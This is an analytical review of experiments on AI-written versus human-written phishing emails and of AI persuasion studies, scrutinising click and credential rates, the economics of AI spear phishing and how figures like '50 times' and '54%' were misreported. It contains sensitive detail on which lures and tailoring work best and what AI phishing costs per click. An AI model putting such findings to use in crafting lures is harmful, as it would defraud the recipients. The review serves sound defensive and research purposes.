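*Lateral Phishing with Large Language Models* (Bethany, Galiopoulos and colleagues, 2024) provides the best evidence on whether AI's performance relative to human writers changes after recipients click. Supporters of a large update cite this study of 9,000 university staff, which compared emails by GPT-4 with emails by a communications professional. Lateral phishing comes from inside an organisation, usually from an account that an attacker has taken over. The university's security team imitated this by sending the emails from internal addresses and letting them bypass the spam filter.

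GPT-4 and the professional each wrote one email for each of three scenarios. The team sent each of 9,129 employees one of the six emails and recorded who clicked and who then entered login details, without storing those details.

| Apparent sender and topic | Clicked: human | Clicked: AI | Entered details: human | Entered details: AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor, professional development | 21.7% | 21.3% | 10.6% | 11.1% |
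| University address, glasses for a solar eclipse | 6.7% | 10.3% | 2.5% | 4.2% |
| Unknown colleague, job offer | 4.5% | 4.8% | 1.2% | 0.9% |
| All three | 10.9% | 12.2% | 4.8% | 5.4% |

Percentages are shares of messages sent unless stated otherwise. AI's success ratio was 1.11 for clicks (95% interval 0.99 to 1.25) and 1.13 for credential submissions (0.94 to 1.35). Of the people who clicked, 44% entered their details, whether AI or the human had written the email.

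AI's small lead came entirely from the eclipse email. Without that scenario, the success ratio was 0.99 for clicks and 1.00 for credentials. The eclipse result is unlikely to be chance, but it compares one AI email with one human email, so it may only show that GPT-4 happened to write a better message about eclipse glasses. The paper's table of statistical tests marks AI's overall lead in clicks as significant, but the reported t-value of 1.84 is just below the usual two-sided threshold.

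The design made a tie more likely. Bethany and colleagues gave GPT-4 and the human professional the same instructions, then adjusted the human's emails to match GPT-4's in sender, subject, urgency and degree of personalisation. This is a sensible way to isolate the effect of wording, and the result is strong evidence that GPT-4's wording was about as good as the professional's. But a human attacker's advantage may lie in choosing whom to impersonate and what to ask for, and the researchers made those choices for both writers.

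Those choices mattered far more than who wrote the email. Staff clicked 4.6 times as often on the supervisor emails as on the job offers, and entered their details about ten times as often. Counting only clicks would have missed more than half of that gap. The choice of outcome can therefore change a success ratio a lot, though it barely changed the ratio between AI and human writers in this experiment.

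The trials by Heiding and colleagues and by Czybik and colleagues can't show whether the same holds for spear phishing, where AI also has to find and use personal details. Their links led to a survey and a training page, not a login form.

The Utrecht thesis, *Impact of AI Personalization on Email Clicks and Conversions*, did follow people beyond the click. It reports that emails personalised by AI got significantly more clicks than generic emails and led more people to complete the requested action. But the generic results came from earlier campaigns, so the effects of any change since then in the staff, their training or the topics of the emails would be counted as effects of AI. No group received tailored emails written by a human, so the thesis can't measure AI's advantage over a skilled writer.

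The thesis suggests that very personal emails may make some people suspicious, which could explain why tailoring to the organisation worked better than tailoring to the individual. If so, a detail that gets someone to click could still make them too suspicious to enter their password.

Some attacks have no email link to click. *The Impact of Emerging Phishing Threats* (Weinz, Zannone and colleagues, 2025) covers QR-code phishing as well as AI-written phishing in organisations. People who scan a code usually open the page on a phone, so researchers have to count page visits instead of email clicks. Credential submissions are a better common measure for comparing such different lures.

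### Why clicks and credential leaks diverge

The share of clickers who go on to enter a password varies a lot between studies.

| Source | Entered credentials, as a share of those who clicked |
|---|---|
| Fortra's simulated campaigns | 37% |
| Bethany and colleagues | 44% |
| NCC Group's simulated campaigns | About 50% |
| Dutch ministry, staff without preparation | 68% |

The security company Fortra analysed 14 million recipients of simulated phishing. According to Campus Technology's *Phishing Report Emphasizes Importance of Building a Security Culture* (2026), 5.42% clicked and 1.99% submitted a password. The security firm NCC Group found about half as many captured credentials as clicks overall, but only a third as many in the health sector and the food and household goods sector.

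We can't tell from these differences which staff are more careful, because the lures and login pages differed too. In the university experiment, about half the people who clicked a supervisor email entered their details, compared with fewer than a quarter of those who clicked a job offer. Both groups worked for the same employer and had similar training.

A login page gives people a second chance to notice that something is wrong. In the survey by Francia and colleagues, 76% of participants' comments about what an email asked them to do were negative, and requests for passwords were a common warning sign. A request to log in may seem normal after a message from a supervisor about an internal form, but odd after an unexpected job offer. Some people also click out of curiosity, without intending to type anything.

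Security professionals increasingly argue that employers should measure more than clicks. Townsend (2026), in *Phishing Research Challenges Conventional Security Awareness Testing*, describes an analysis of 2.47 million simulated attacks that supports measuring credential leaks and reporting as well. The training company Pistachio agrees. In its *A year of phishing behaviour in SMB and mid-market organisations*, the organisations with the strongest signs of resilience didn't always have the lowest click rates. After 12 months, users reported suspicious emails nearly twice as often as they clicked them.

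Click rates also differ because they measure different things. Pistachio's *Phishing Behaviour Report 2026* (2026) gives the share of people who clicked at least once in a year, which ranges from 26% in design departments to 41% in construction. Fortra's 5.42% is the share of recipients who clicked in a campaign. Someone who receives 12 lures and has a 4% chance of clicking on each has a 39% chance of clicking on at least one. A forecaster who compared a yearly rate with a rate per message would therefore see a large effect where there was none.

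AI and human lures that get the same number of clicks could also differ in how often people report them. If people report AI lures less often, security teams will find them later, and more recipients will have time to fall for them. Bethany and colleagues compared AI and human lures only on opens, clicks and entered details, so their results don't show whether reporting rates differ.

### From a click to a profit

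Heiding and colleagues' profit model uses click rates from their own trial. Its $136 payoff is an industry estimate that averages over password theft, fraud and ransomware.

The conversion rate, the chance that a click leads to payment, is the part borrowed from marketing. The low value (0.6%) is for real estate, the middle value (2.35%) is the median across industries, and the high value (7.9%) is for food and drink. There is no particular reason to expect phishing to resemble any of these, though the high value happens to be close to the 7.42% that Oest and colleagues found in real attacks on one financial company's customers.

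The model uses the same conversion rate for AI and human lures. The university experiment supports this assumption for credentials, since 44% of those who clicked in each group entered their details, but nobody has tested it for money lost.

*Spear Phishing With Large Language Models* estimated in 2023 that Anthropic's Claude could write 1,000 tailored emails for $10 in under two hours. Heiding and colleagues budget four cents for each AI email, plus one cent for every email, AI-written or not, to replace web domains that filters have blocked. They also add the attacker's time, valued at either the US average wage of $34.55 an hour or a global average of $2.25.

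At the global wage and the middle conversion rate, the calculation for one message is:

- **Expert:** $136 × 54.2% × 2.35% = $1.73 in expected revenue. Half an hour of work and the domain cost $1.14, which leaves about $0.60.
- **AI:** $136 × 53.8% × 2.35% = $1.72 in expected revenue. One minute of work, the AI and the domain cost $0.09, which leaves about $1.63.

AI is therefore 2.7 times as profitable per message. But the expert can send only two messages an hour, and a person using AI can send 60. Per hour, the person using AI makes about $98 and the expert about $1.20, a ratio of roughly 82.

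### Where "50 times" comes from

The paper's claim that AI raises profits by up to 50 times doesn't match any of its results. The table below gives hourly profit after subtracting what the attacker could have earned in an ordinary job.

| Hourly wage | Conversion rate | Expert's profit per hour | AI's profit per hour | AI's profit ÷ expert's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2.25 | 0.6% | −$1.40 | $21.10 | Expert loses money |
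| $2.25 | 2.35% | $1.20 | $98.00 | About 82 |
| $2.25 | 7.9% | $9.40 | $341.90 | About 36 |
| $34.55 | 0.6% | −$33.70 | −$11.20 | Both lose money |
| $34.55 | 2.35% | −$31.10 | $65.70 | Expert loses money |
| $34.55 | 7.9% | −$22.90 | $309.60 | Expert loses money |

The experts make a profit in only two of the six cases, so only those two have a meaningful ratio. A ratio of 50 would require a conversion rate of about 3.6%, which the paper doesn't use. At a rate of about 1.5%, the experts would barely break even, so the ratio would be extremely large.

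The payoff has the same effect as the conversion rate, because the model multiplies the two. At the middle conversion rate, halving the $136 payoff would turn the expert's small profit into a loss, while raising it tenfold would reduce the ratio from 82 to about 32. With richer victims, the cost of the attacker's time matters less, and the ratio falls towards 30, which is the expert's 30 minutes divided by the AI's one.

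The 30-minute figure is the biggest problem. The researchers needed roughly that long to research one person and write them an individual email. But the experts' 54% click rate comes from a single email that they sent to all 24 people in their group. The model therefore combines the click rate of a shared email with the time needed for individual ones.

If the expert's half hour covers all 24 recipients, each message takes 75 seconds. At the global wage and the middle conversion rate, the expert then makes about $80 an hour, and AI's advantage shrinks from 82 times to 1.2 times.

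Heiding and colleagues can reasonably reply that one email wouldn't suit a large and varied group. A human would then have to write individual emails, and their click rate might be higher than 54%. In Braunschweig, individual emails written by a human got more than twice the click rate of the AI ones. Either way, the figure of 50 is not a reliable estimate of what AI adds for a skilled attacker.

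The hourly profits also leave out the cost of building the AI system. Heiding and colleagues estimate this at 260 hours of an engineer's time, or $16,120. At the global wage, an attacker would have to target about 2,800 people to recover that cost at the high conversion rate, 9,900 at the middle one and 46,000 at the low one.

The paper also concludes that AI becomes more profitable than human experts at around 5,000 targets. But its own inputs suggest that it would take about 15,500 messages to recover the cost of the system, because AI saves the attacker only about $1.04 per message at the global wage. A criminal who rents a finished tool could break even much sooner.

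### The cost of a click in Braunschweig

The Braunschweig experiment by Czybik and colleagues allows a simpler comparison, cost per click, which needs no assumptions about payoffs or conversion rates. Each AI spear-phishing email cost about three cents, and about one in ten recipients clicked, so each click cost about $0.30. The human writer spent seven minutes on each email and got clicks from 24.2% of recipients, or about 29 minutes per click. At the US wage of $34.55 an hour, each of those clicks cost about $17.

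AI was less than half as persuasive per message but more than 50 times cheaper per click, not counting set-up labour. The similarity to the 50 in the profit claim is a coincidence. The cost ratio also depends heavily on the wage. At $2.25 an hour, a click on a human-written email costs about $1.08, and AI is less than four times cheaper. Someone with the skills of the senior researcher who wrote those emails could probably earn more than $2.25 an hour, so the saving for most criminals is probably between these two estimates.

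Generic phishing is cheaper still, but *Devising and Detecting Phishing* argues that AI narrows the cost difference enough to give attackers a reason to switch to spear phishing. The Braunschweig figures support that argument. Among people with public information, AI tailoring raised the click rate from 5.9% to 10.4%, or 4.5 extra clicks per 100 messages. At three cents a message, each extra click cost about 66 cents.

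With the payoff and conversion rates Heiding and colleagues use, a click is worth $0.82, $3.20 or $10.74. AI tailoring would therefore be profitable at all three values, though only barely at the lowest.

Emails that cost more per click can still earn more per target. Suppose a click is worth $3.20 and a skilled writer costs $2.25 an hour. After paying for the writing, an attacker would earn about 51 cents per target from the human emails and about 30 cents from the AI emails. An attacker with a short list of targets would therefore earn more from the human emails, unless a stronger model closed the gap in click rates.

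## Who publishes phishing results and what goes unpublished

Security companies, academics, AI developers and journalists decide which phishing tests the public hears about. They all benefit more from some results than from others, though not always from results that make AI look dangerous. In several published comparisons, AI did worse than human writers, but the results where AI did better have spread much further.

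### Who gains from which result

A company that sells phishing training benefits if customers believe that AI has made phishing more dangerous, so it has a reason to report a high success ratio for AI. It also benefits if people who take its training rarely click, so it has a reason to report low click rates for every kind of lure. In its 2025 report, Hoxhunt says both that AI can now beat elite human attackers and that Hoxhunt's own kind of training still protects people, while "compliance-based" training falls short. Researchers with no training to sell have been more pessimistic about training. When UC San Diego announced the study by Ho and colleagues, it said that training programmes don't prevent employees from falling for phishing.

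Academics need results that reviewers find new and important, which in most fields makes findings of no difference hard to publish. But a finding that AI writes as well as a person is alarming enough to interest a journal. Czybik and colleagues included one in their abstract, reporting that AI spear phishing had a similar advantage over generic emails written by humans and generic emails written by AI. A finding that AI does clearly worse may be harder to publish, because reviewers can dismiss it as a test of an old model.

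Academics also cite vendors' statistics to explain why their topic matters. Chen and colleagues open their review with a training company's estimate that 82.6% of phishing emails showed signs of AI use. Hoxhunt's estimate of under 5%, for emails that got past filters, would have made AI use look much less common.

AI developers could gain whether or not a study finds their model persuasive. Evidence that a model persuades people well advertises it, but also invites regulation and blame for fraud. Microsoft sells email security, so it has a further reason to describe AI attacks as a growing threat. The contributor list in Microsoft's 2025 report includes a data team that helps craft the messages around the company's metrics and "ensures that the messages align with Microsoft's perspectives". Nothing in the list connects that team to the phishing figures in particular.

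Slow publication pushes estimates down, because attackers have moved on to better models by the time a trial like Heiding and colleagues' reaches a journal. Researchers also withhold material that could help criminals. Chen and colleagues withheld some of the phishing samples they reproduced, which is responsible but makes their results harder to check.

### Hoxhunt's three tests

Hoxhunt has published three comparisons between AI and its red team.

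| Test | Click rate, AI lures | Click rate, human lures | AI's success ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 2.9% | 4.2% | 0.69 |
| November 2024 | 2.1% | 2.3% | 0.91 |
| March 2025 | 2.78% | 2.25% | 1.24 |

The click rates are shares of users, and Hoxhunt doesn't specify whether it counted messages sent or delivered.

In 2023 the red team and ChatGPT each wrote a phishing lure from the same prompt. Hoxhunt (2023) analysed more than 53,000 users in over 100 countries and announced the result as "Humans 1, AI 0". So the vendor published a clear defeat for AI when ChatGPT was attracting enormous attention. The result still suited the company, which used it to urge customers to change their employees' behaviour faster.

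For the later tests, Hoxhunt built an AI agent with access to each user's role and country, and sent 70,000 of its lures in each round. If the same number of people received human lures, the 95% interval for the March 2025 ratio is about 1.16 to 1.32, so chance is unlikely to explain AI's lead.

The design is a bigger concern, because Hoxhunt doesn't report how many people received the human lures or whether it assigned users to AI or human lures at random. In November 2024, AI lures did better against novices, while human lures did much better against people with more than six months of training. A different mix of novices and experienced users in the two groups could therefore have produced a gap even if the lures were equally good.

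The agent also wrote some lures from scratch and improved others that humans had written. Hoxhunt gives one click rate for both, so some of the "AI" clicks may come from emails that a human had largely written. This makes the result more informative about criminals who use AI as an editor, but less informative about whether AI alone can beat a person.

Hoxhunt advertises a "55% improvement" in AI relative to humans. It gets this figure by adding the 31% by which AI trailed in 2023 to the 24% by which it led in 2025. The two percentages have different bases. The first is a share of the human click rate in 2023, which was 4.2%, and the second is a share of the human click rate in 2025, which was 2.25%. The success ratio rose from 0.69 to 1.24, which is an increase of about 80%:

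1.24 ÷ 0.69 ≈ 1.79.

Hoxhunt's table shows why the subtraction fails. It lists the same results, expressed as human performance relative to AI, as a "142% decline", but a success ratio can't fall by more than 100%. The human-to-AI ratio fell by 44%.

So the advertised figure understates the change in the ratio. But it also gives a misleading impression of where the change came from, which becomes clear if we split it into two parts:

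1.79 ≈ (2.78 ÷ 2.9) × (4.2 ÷ 2.25) ≈ 0.96 × 1.87.

The ratio therefore rose only because the human click rate fell, a drop that Osterman Research had pointed out. SecurityWeek nevertheless reported that AI had improved the effectiveness of spear phishing by 55%, and SiliconANGLE's *AI phishing hits its Skynet moment as agents outperform human red teams* (2025) took its headline from Hoxhunt's phrase.

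To make the series more useful, Osterman Research also suggested running another round six months later and giving the same test to people trained by other methods, who wouldn't have had a chance to learn the red team's habits.

### IBM's test in 2023

IBM's phishing team also published a result in which the AI email did worse than the human one. Stephanie Carruthers, who led the test, described it in Security Intelligence, IBM's security publication. The team used five prompts to get a phishing email about career advancement from ChatGPT in five minutes. The human email took about 16 hours, the team's usual time. Its writers read the target company's blog and employee reviews, found a new wellness programme and wrote a short survey invitation about it.

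SecurityWeek reported that 800 employees of a healthcare company received each email. ABA Banking Journal (2023) reported click rates of 14% for the human email and 11% for the AI email. Employees also reported the AI email as suspicious more often.

If these are shares of the 800 messages sent, AI's success ratio was 0.79, with an interval of about 0.60 to 1.02, so the humans' win falls just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. The test also used only one email from each side, so the result may reflect the appeal of a wellness survey rather than the writers' skill. The model is more than three years old, so the test is now mainly of historical interest.

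TechRepublic described the human click rate as 3% better. The gap was three percentage points, which made the human rate 27% better.

Carruthers writes phishing emails for a living, and her team sells human expertise, so it benefits when humans win. But she also said it was important that AI had come so close. The result could still serve as a warning about AI even though AI lost, as Hoxhunt's did in 2023.

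Three organisations had agreed to take part, but two withdrew after seeing the emails because they expected too many employees to click. If other companies do the same, the most effective lures will rarely appear in published tests, and published click rates will be lower than a determined attacker could achieve. The effect on the ratio between AI and human success rates is unclear, because the two organisations had seen both the human and the AI email.

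### From a ranking exercise to "fooled"

KSL reported in September 2026 that AI messages fooled people 28% of the time and human messages 21%, but the researchers didn't actually fool anyone in the underlying study, a pilot at Brigham Young University.

Each of the study's 25 participants described their job, workplace, hobbies, city and a recent online post. GPT-4 used these details to write six text messages per person, and students wrote another six. According to Paubox, the students were undergraduates taking a course on deception and had up to fifteen minutes, and reviewers discarded about a third of their messages as unusable.

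The researchers then printed all 12 messages and asked the participant to sort them from most to least convincing. The participant placed a marker where they would stop clicking. Of the 150 AI messages, 42 (28%) were above the marker, compared with 32 (21.3%) of the 150 student messages.

GPT-4's success ratio against novices was 1.31. If we treat the 300 judgements as independent, the interval is about 0.88 to 1.96, which includes 1, so the study found no significant difference between them. The topic of the message mattered more than whether GPT-4 or a novice wrote it. Participants said they would click 38% of the messages about their jobs, 19% of those about hobbies and 17% of those about social media. Jobs differed significantly from each of the other two topics.

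The human baseline was unusual because it came from students with 15 minutes, who are much weaker than a professional team with 16 hours, and because their worst messages were discarded, which made them look better than they were. The result is some evidence that GPT-4 could at least match beginners, but it can't show how either would do against people who receive a message unexpectedly on their phones.

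KSL also reported that AI matched or outperformed humans "in 80% of cases", but it seems to have misread a probability. One of the study's statistical models gave about an 80% chance that AI messages were truly more likely than human ones to get a click, by any margin. Someone can be 80% sure that a coin slightly favours heads without expecting heads on 80% of tosses. Under the same model, the chance that AI messages had at least 1.5 times the odds of a click was only 20%.

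The journalists probably didn't introduce these errors. The Daily Herald's *Raising the alarm* (2026) attributes the word "fooled" to the university and the 80% claim to Jerson Francia, one of the researchers. It also mentions that participants ranked the messages and that the study began about three years earlier, details that would have helped KSL's readers. Francia told KSL that the research showed "how sophisticated the current state of AI is", but the study used GPT-4, and Chen and colleagues list a 2024 preprint of it.

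Another number in KSL's story almost certainly comes from a different study by some of the same researchers. The story describes messages that mention a coworker as 2.3 times more likely to get a click than generic ones. That figure matches the odds ratio in *Engineered Persuasion*, where the ratio of success rates was only 1.35.

### How others reused the 54% figure

Heiding and colleagues state all four click rates in their abstract, which show that human experts tied with AI. Some reporters included this tie, and heise online's *Researchers: AI makes phishing more effective* said at the top that AI was on a par with human spear phishing. But another story about the preprint was headlined *AI phishing scams are now more effective than manmade ones* and compared AI's 54% click rate with 12% for "generic, manmade emails".

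Microsoft's 2025 report brought the comparison to a much larger audience but left out the experts' result and the sample size. Its footnote to the preprint follows a sentence about profits and mentions only the claim that AI can make phishing 50 times as profitable. A reader who checked the footnote wouldn't learn that the click rates came from the same small trial.

Later accounts changed what the 12% meant. Like PC Gamer, Paubox's *Microsoft: AI makes phishing 4.5x more effective and far more profitable* treated it as the rate for human phishing, describing the emails as "written manually". Paubox also attributed the extra profit partly to higher engagement, although the model behind the claim used almost the same click rate for AI and the experts. 112.ua's headline, *AI Phishing Rises by 450%*, presented a ratio of click rates as growth in the number of attacks. That story cited Korrespondent.net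 and The Register for Microsoft's report, so its readers were four steps from the trial.

Microsoft's own account of the 54% figure also changed. An endnote to its infographic attributes the data to the company's incident response team unless otherwise stated, and no other source is given beside the 54%. Then Microsoft's *Threat actor abuse of AI accelerates from tool to cyberattack surface* (2026) said "we are seeing click-through rates reach 54%" when attackers build AI into phishing operations, compared with roughly 12% for traditional campaigns. It called this a 450% increase, but a rise from 12% to 54% is a 350% increase.

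The new post apparently presents results from a controlled trial with students and researchers as an observation about criminals. Microsoft could have observed the same two percentages in real attacks, but this is very unlikely. The post gives no sample or method for them, and its only footnote leads back to the 2025 report.

Chen and colleagues then brought the 54% figure back into the academic literature by citing Microsoft's post for it in their introduction. Their table of 56 core papers includes the earlier study by Heiding and colleagues, but not the trial that produced the figure. A careful reader could therefore mistake Microsoft's figure and the trial's result for two independent findings.

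### How a significance threshold exaggerates small studies

Forecasters can't trace unpublished results the way they can trace a recycled figure to its source. Researchers usually call a difference statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least that large less than 5% of the time. If journals, companies or reporters ignore results that miss this threshold, the published results will exaggerate the true effect, especially when studies are small.

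Suppose two groups of 25 people each receive a lure, and the click rates are near 50%. The standard error of the difference between the rates measures how much it would typically vary by chance:

√(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 25 + 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 25) ≈ 0.14, or 14 percentage points.

To be significant, a difference must be about twice as large, or 28 points. That is seven extra clicks, such as 16 in one group and 9 in the other.

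Now suppose that AI's true advantage is 8 points. A study of this size can find a significant difference only if luck raises the measured advantage to at least 28 points, 3.5 times the true one. Significant results from larger studies exaggerate the advantage less.

| People per group | Smallest significant difference | Chance of a significant win for AI | Average lead in those wins |
|---|---|---|---|
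| 25 | 28 points | 8% | 34 points |
| 100 | 14 points | 20% | 18 points |
| 400 | 7 points | 62% | 10 points |
| 1,000 | 4 points | 95% | 8 points |

These approximate calculations assume a true advantage of 8 points. With 25 people per group, the average statistically significant win would be more than four times the true advantage, even if every researcher were honest and made no calculation errors.

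Selection of this kind may have inflated the best-known ratio in AI phishing. In the trial by Heiding and colleagues, three of the 26 people in the control group clicked. An AI group of the same size needed at least nine clicks, a ratio of 3, for a statistically significant increase. The observed ratio was 4.7. If the true ratio had been 1.8, as in the fairest comparison from Braunschweig, a trial this small would usually have found no significant effect, and any significant result would have overstated the ratio. The two experiments used different emails and different people, so their true ratios may differ. But the smaller study reported a much larger effect, as we would expect from this kind of selection.

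The comparison with human experts has the opposite problem, since small trials can miss even large differences. If the true click rates were 54% for experts and 40% for AI, a trial with 25 people per group would find no significant difference about 83% of the time. Researchers could describe AI as "on par" when it was 14 percentage points behind. A true AI lead of the same size would be almost as easy to miss. Since ties with experts attract attention, many small trials could fill the literature with apparent ties, whichever side was better.

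### Unpublished tests and missing checks

Researchers seem to publish comparisons with human writers even when AI loses. AI did clearly worse in Hoxhunt's first test, in the 2023 volunteer study when GPT-4 worked alone, and in the Braunschweig study. It came close to human writers in several others, including the experiment by Bethany and colleagues on 9,000 university staff. Of these, only Hoxhunt's March 2025 test showed a clear overall win for AI over skilled writers. Strong selection in favour of AI would have left fewer defeats, so much of the exaggeration seems to arise after publication, when companies and reporters choose which comparison to repeat.

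This is weak reassurance, because nobody knows how many tests go unpublished. Security companies constantly run simulated phishing campaigns and can compare AI-written and human-written lures whenever they like. They might keep a dull result private because it makes poor marketing, or a very alarming one because it would embarrass a customer.

Preregistration would help outsiders see what goes unpublished. Researchers who preregister a study publish their planned comparison, main outcome and sample size before they collect the data. Neither Hoxhunt nor IBM describes doing this. Hoxhunt calls its series an ongoing experiment and kept refining its agent between rounds, so a registered schedule would show whether the three published rounds were the only ones. Without one, outsiders can't tell whether Hoxhunt planned the March 2025 test in advance or chose to announce that result because its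 agent had won.

A meta-analysis, which averages results across many studies, would make better use of the small trials. Chen and colleagues narrowed 10,400 search records to 56 core papers, which they used to classify ways of generating phishing and to test detectors. They did not estimate an average success ratio, and they warn that publication bias may affect their collection. A meta-analysis would have the same bias if it included only studies selected for statistically significant results.

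Statisticians can sometimes detect missing studies by checking whether small studies report larger effects than big ones. The check works poorly with fewer than about ten studies, and it assumes that the studies measure roughly the same thing. The AI phishing tests compare different models with human baselines that range from a student's text message to 16 hours of professional work, so a difference between small and large studies could easily have a cause other than missing studies.

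A forecaster therefore can't calculate a correction for unpublished results. For comparisons with generic phishing, it makes sense to shrink the large ratios from small trials towards those from large experiments. For comparisons with skilled humans, missing results could move the estimate up or down, so it makes more sense to widen the range around it.

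## Does success at phishing predict success at persuasion?

Even a large, fair and fully published phishing experiment would measure only how often people do something quick for a sender they have misidentified. But a voter who switches sides has to accept a claim, and so does a retiree who moves their savings to a new investment platform, often after days of conversation.

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) describes two psychological theories that could help explain how phishing differs from persuasion. In the first, people sometimes think through the arguments (the central route) and sometimes rely on cues such as who seems to be speaking (the peripheral route). Phishing mostly exploits the peripheral route. In the second, people react differently once they recognise an attempt to persuade them. A phishing lure usually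 fails once the target recognises it, but in persuasion experiments many people change their minds even when the other side's aim is obvious.

### Why the skill might carry over, and why it might not

Success at phishing might predict success at persuasion because the two tasks require some of the same skills. Good phishers and good persuaders both find out what someone cares about, use what they know about the person, and write fluently in a suitable tone. If those skills explain AI's results in phishing, a model that gets better at phishing should also get better at persuasion.

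The argument against a link is that each task rewards things that hardly matter in the other. A phishing email depends on a believable sender and a topic that seems to need attention. A persuader has to give reasons, answer objections and keep the other person talking, and a single email leaves little room for that.

The cleanest test would rank the same models on both phishing and persuasion, using human recipients. The phishing and persuasion trials have used different models, people and outcomes, so forecasters have to check each shared skill separately.

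### Personal details help an email more than an argument

Tailoring is the easiest skill to compare between phishing and persuasion. In the Braunschweig experiment, AI spear phishing got about 1.8 times as many clicks as generic phishing sent to similar people. If tailoring helped as much in arguments, giving an AI information about its conversation partner should make it much more persuasive.

Success at phishing doesn't predict success at persuasion. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, 2025) had 19 models argue about 707 political issues with nearly 77,000 British adults, who rated their agreement with a statement before and after. Some models received the person's initial opinion and reasons for it, and some also received details such as age and party. Personalisation added 0.43 percentage points to the average shift in opinion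 (95% interval 0.22 to 0.64), and no method of personalising added more than one point. A model with only a basic instruction to persuade shifted opinion by 8.3 points, so personalisation increased the effect by roughly 5%.

The comparison is imperfect because the models in Braunschweig used people's work and research interests, while these models used opinions and demographics. A model without a profile could also learn about the person during the conversation. Still, the difference makes sense because personal details help a stranger's email seem relevant and genuine, whereas these participants had already agreed to talk.

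Telling models to concentrate on facts and evidence helped much more, raising the shift in opinion to 10.6 points, 27% more than with the basic instruction. Across strategies, each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. The methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

The study also gives reason for caution in extrapolating from phishing to future models. Ten times as much computing power in training was associated with only 1.6 points more persuasion. Two versions of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size, differed by 3.5 points because OpenAI had trained them differently after the initial stage. A small open model gained about three points when the researchers had it generate several replies and pick the one a second model rated most persuasive. The latest model's skill at writing lures is therefore weak evidence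 of how well a model deliberately tuned to persuade would argue.

### AI's advantage in conversation comes largely from volume

In 2025, AI and humans were about equally persuasive on average, much like the ties in phishing experiments. Hölbling and colleagues combined 12 comparisons from seven studies with 17,422 participants. They estimated that AI was more persuasive than humans by 0.02 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from −0.05 to 0.09.

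About three-quarters of the variation between the results behind that average reflected real differences between the studies rather than chance. Seven of the 12 comparisons used a single written message instead of a conversation, and five used GPT-3 or GPT-3.5. The search for studies ended in May 2025. When the researchers considered the model, topic and format together, conversations favoured AI much more than single messages did. But they were fitting five factors to 12 results, and they warn that the pattern may not be real.

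A much larger experiment has since found that AI was clearly more persuasive than humans. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, recruited 6,923 participants and 295 human persuaders. In the first three of their four studies, each participant rated their agreement with a UK policy position from 0 to 100, chatted by text for about 14 minutes with a human or an AI, and rated their agreement again. Participants weren't told which they were talking to. The control group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

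The human baseline was far stronger than in most phishing trials. All 56 debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours preparing and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Forty-three of them returned after practising for about eight hours with a coaching tool, which let them argue with the AI and see what it would have written in their place.

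| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion, compared with control | AI's lead | AI's shift ÷ theirs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 points | 8.2 points | 2.7 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points | 1.8 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points | 1.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points | 1.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points | 1.4 |

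The last column is a new calculation from the other two. It compares average shifts on a scale, not success rates. A closer equivalent to a success rate is the share of opponents who ended up supporting the position, which was 48% after talking to AI and between 24% and 34% after talking to humans, depending on the group.

The AI replied almost instantly with an average of 294 words, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points (interval −1.7 to 1.6), and the number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12.

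In the experiment on 9,000 university staff, GPT-4 and a communications professional wrote phishing emails that matched in subject and urgency, and the emails were about equally effective. AI seems to be about as good as a skilled human when both write about the same amount. Its lead in long chats comes from writing more, which phishing experiments don't test because emails are short whoever writes them. A forecaster who concluded from the phishing ties that AI would also tie in conversation would have underestimated it.

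The debaters lost while using chat software that stopped them from pasting in prepared text or typing while they waited for a reply. A human who can use prepared answers, or who already knows the other person, might do better.

### Changing opinions and changing behaviour

Scammers want money rather than agreement, so the fourth study by Hackenburg and colleagues measured donations. People who had just earned a £1 bonus talked to either an AI or one of 18 professional canvassers, then chose how much of the bonus to give to Save the Children. The canvassers' firm had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with the control group, AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers by 6.6 pence.

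AI was about three times as effective, but that ratio is imprecise because the canvassers' true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. The ratio also shouldn't be compared with a success ratio in phishing, because phishing experiments count how many people comply, while much of AI's lead came from donors who gave more. The share of people who gave anything is a better comparison, and it was only six percentage points higher after talking to AI than after talking to a canvasser.

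The stakes were also tiny, and giving to a children's charity isn't against most people's interests, so the result hardly tests Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about the limits of AI persuasion.

An AI's effect on people's opinions is a poor guide to its effect on even small actions. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), AI models tried to persuade 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. Signing rose by 12.8 percentage points in the first study and 19.7 in the second. But the models and instructions that changed opinions most weren't the ones that produced the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 conditions in the first study and 0.18 across eight strategies in the second.

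With so few conditions, those correlations are very uncertain. The 95% intervals run from about −0.5 to 0.5 and from about −0.6 to 0.8, so a moderate link is still possible. But other results also suggest that changing opinions and getting signatures work differently. Concentrating on facts was among the best strategies for changing opinions but the worst of the eight for getting signatures. Opinions moved most among people who had opposed the petition, while signing rose most among people who already supported it.

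If changing someone's mind and getting them to act are this loosely related within a single conversation, a forecaster has little reason to expect phishing success to predict either. Phishing is arguably more like getting someone to sign a petition than changing their mind, because phishing and petitions both require a quick action that the person is already fairly willing to take. But the petition studies had no human persuaders, so they can't show whether AI would be better than humans at getting people to act.

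The effects on opinion also fade. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months after the debates, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 and the humans' from 7.3 to 0.4. There was no detectable effect on new donations after four and a half months. The fading matters a lot for an election months away but much less for fraud, since a victim who has second thoughts the next day has already sent the money.

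### Most people never have the conversation

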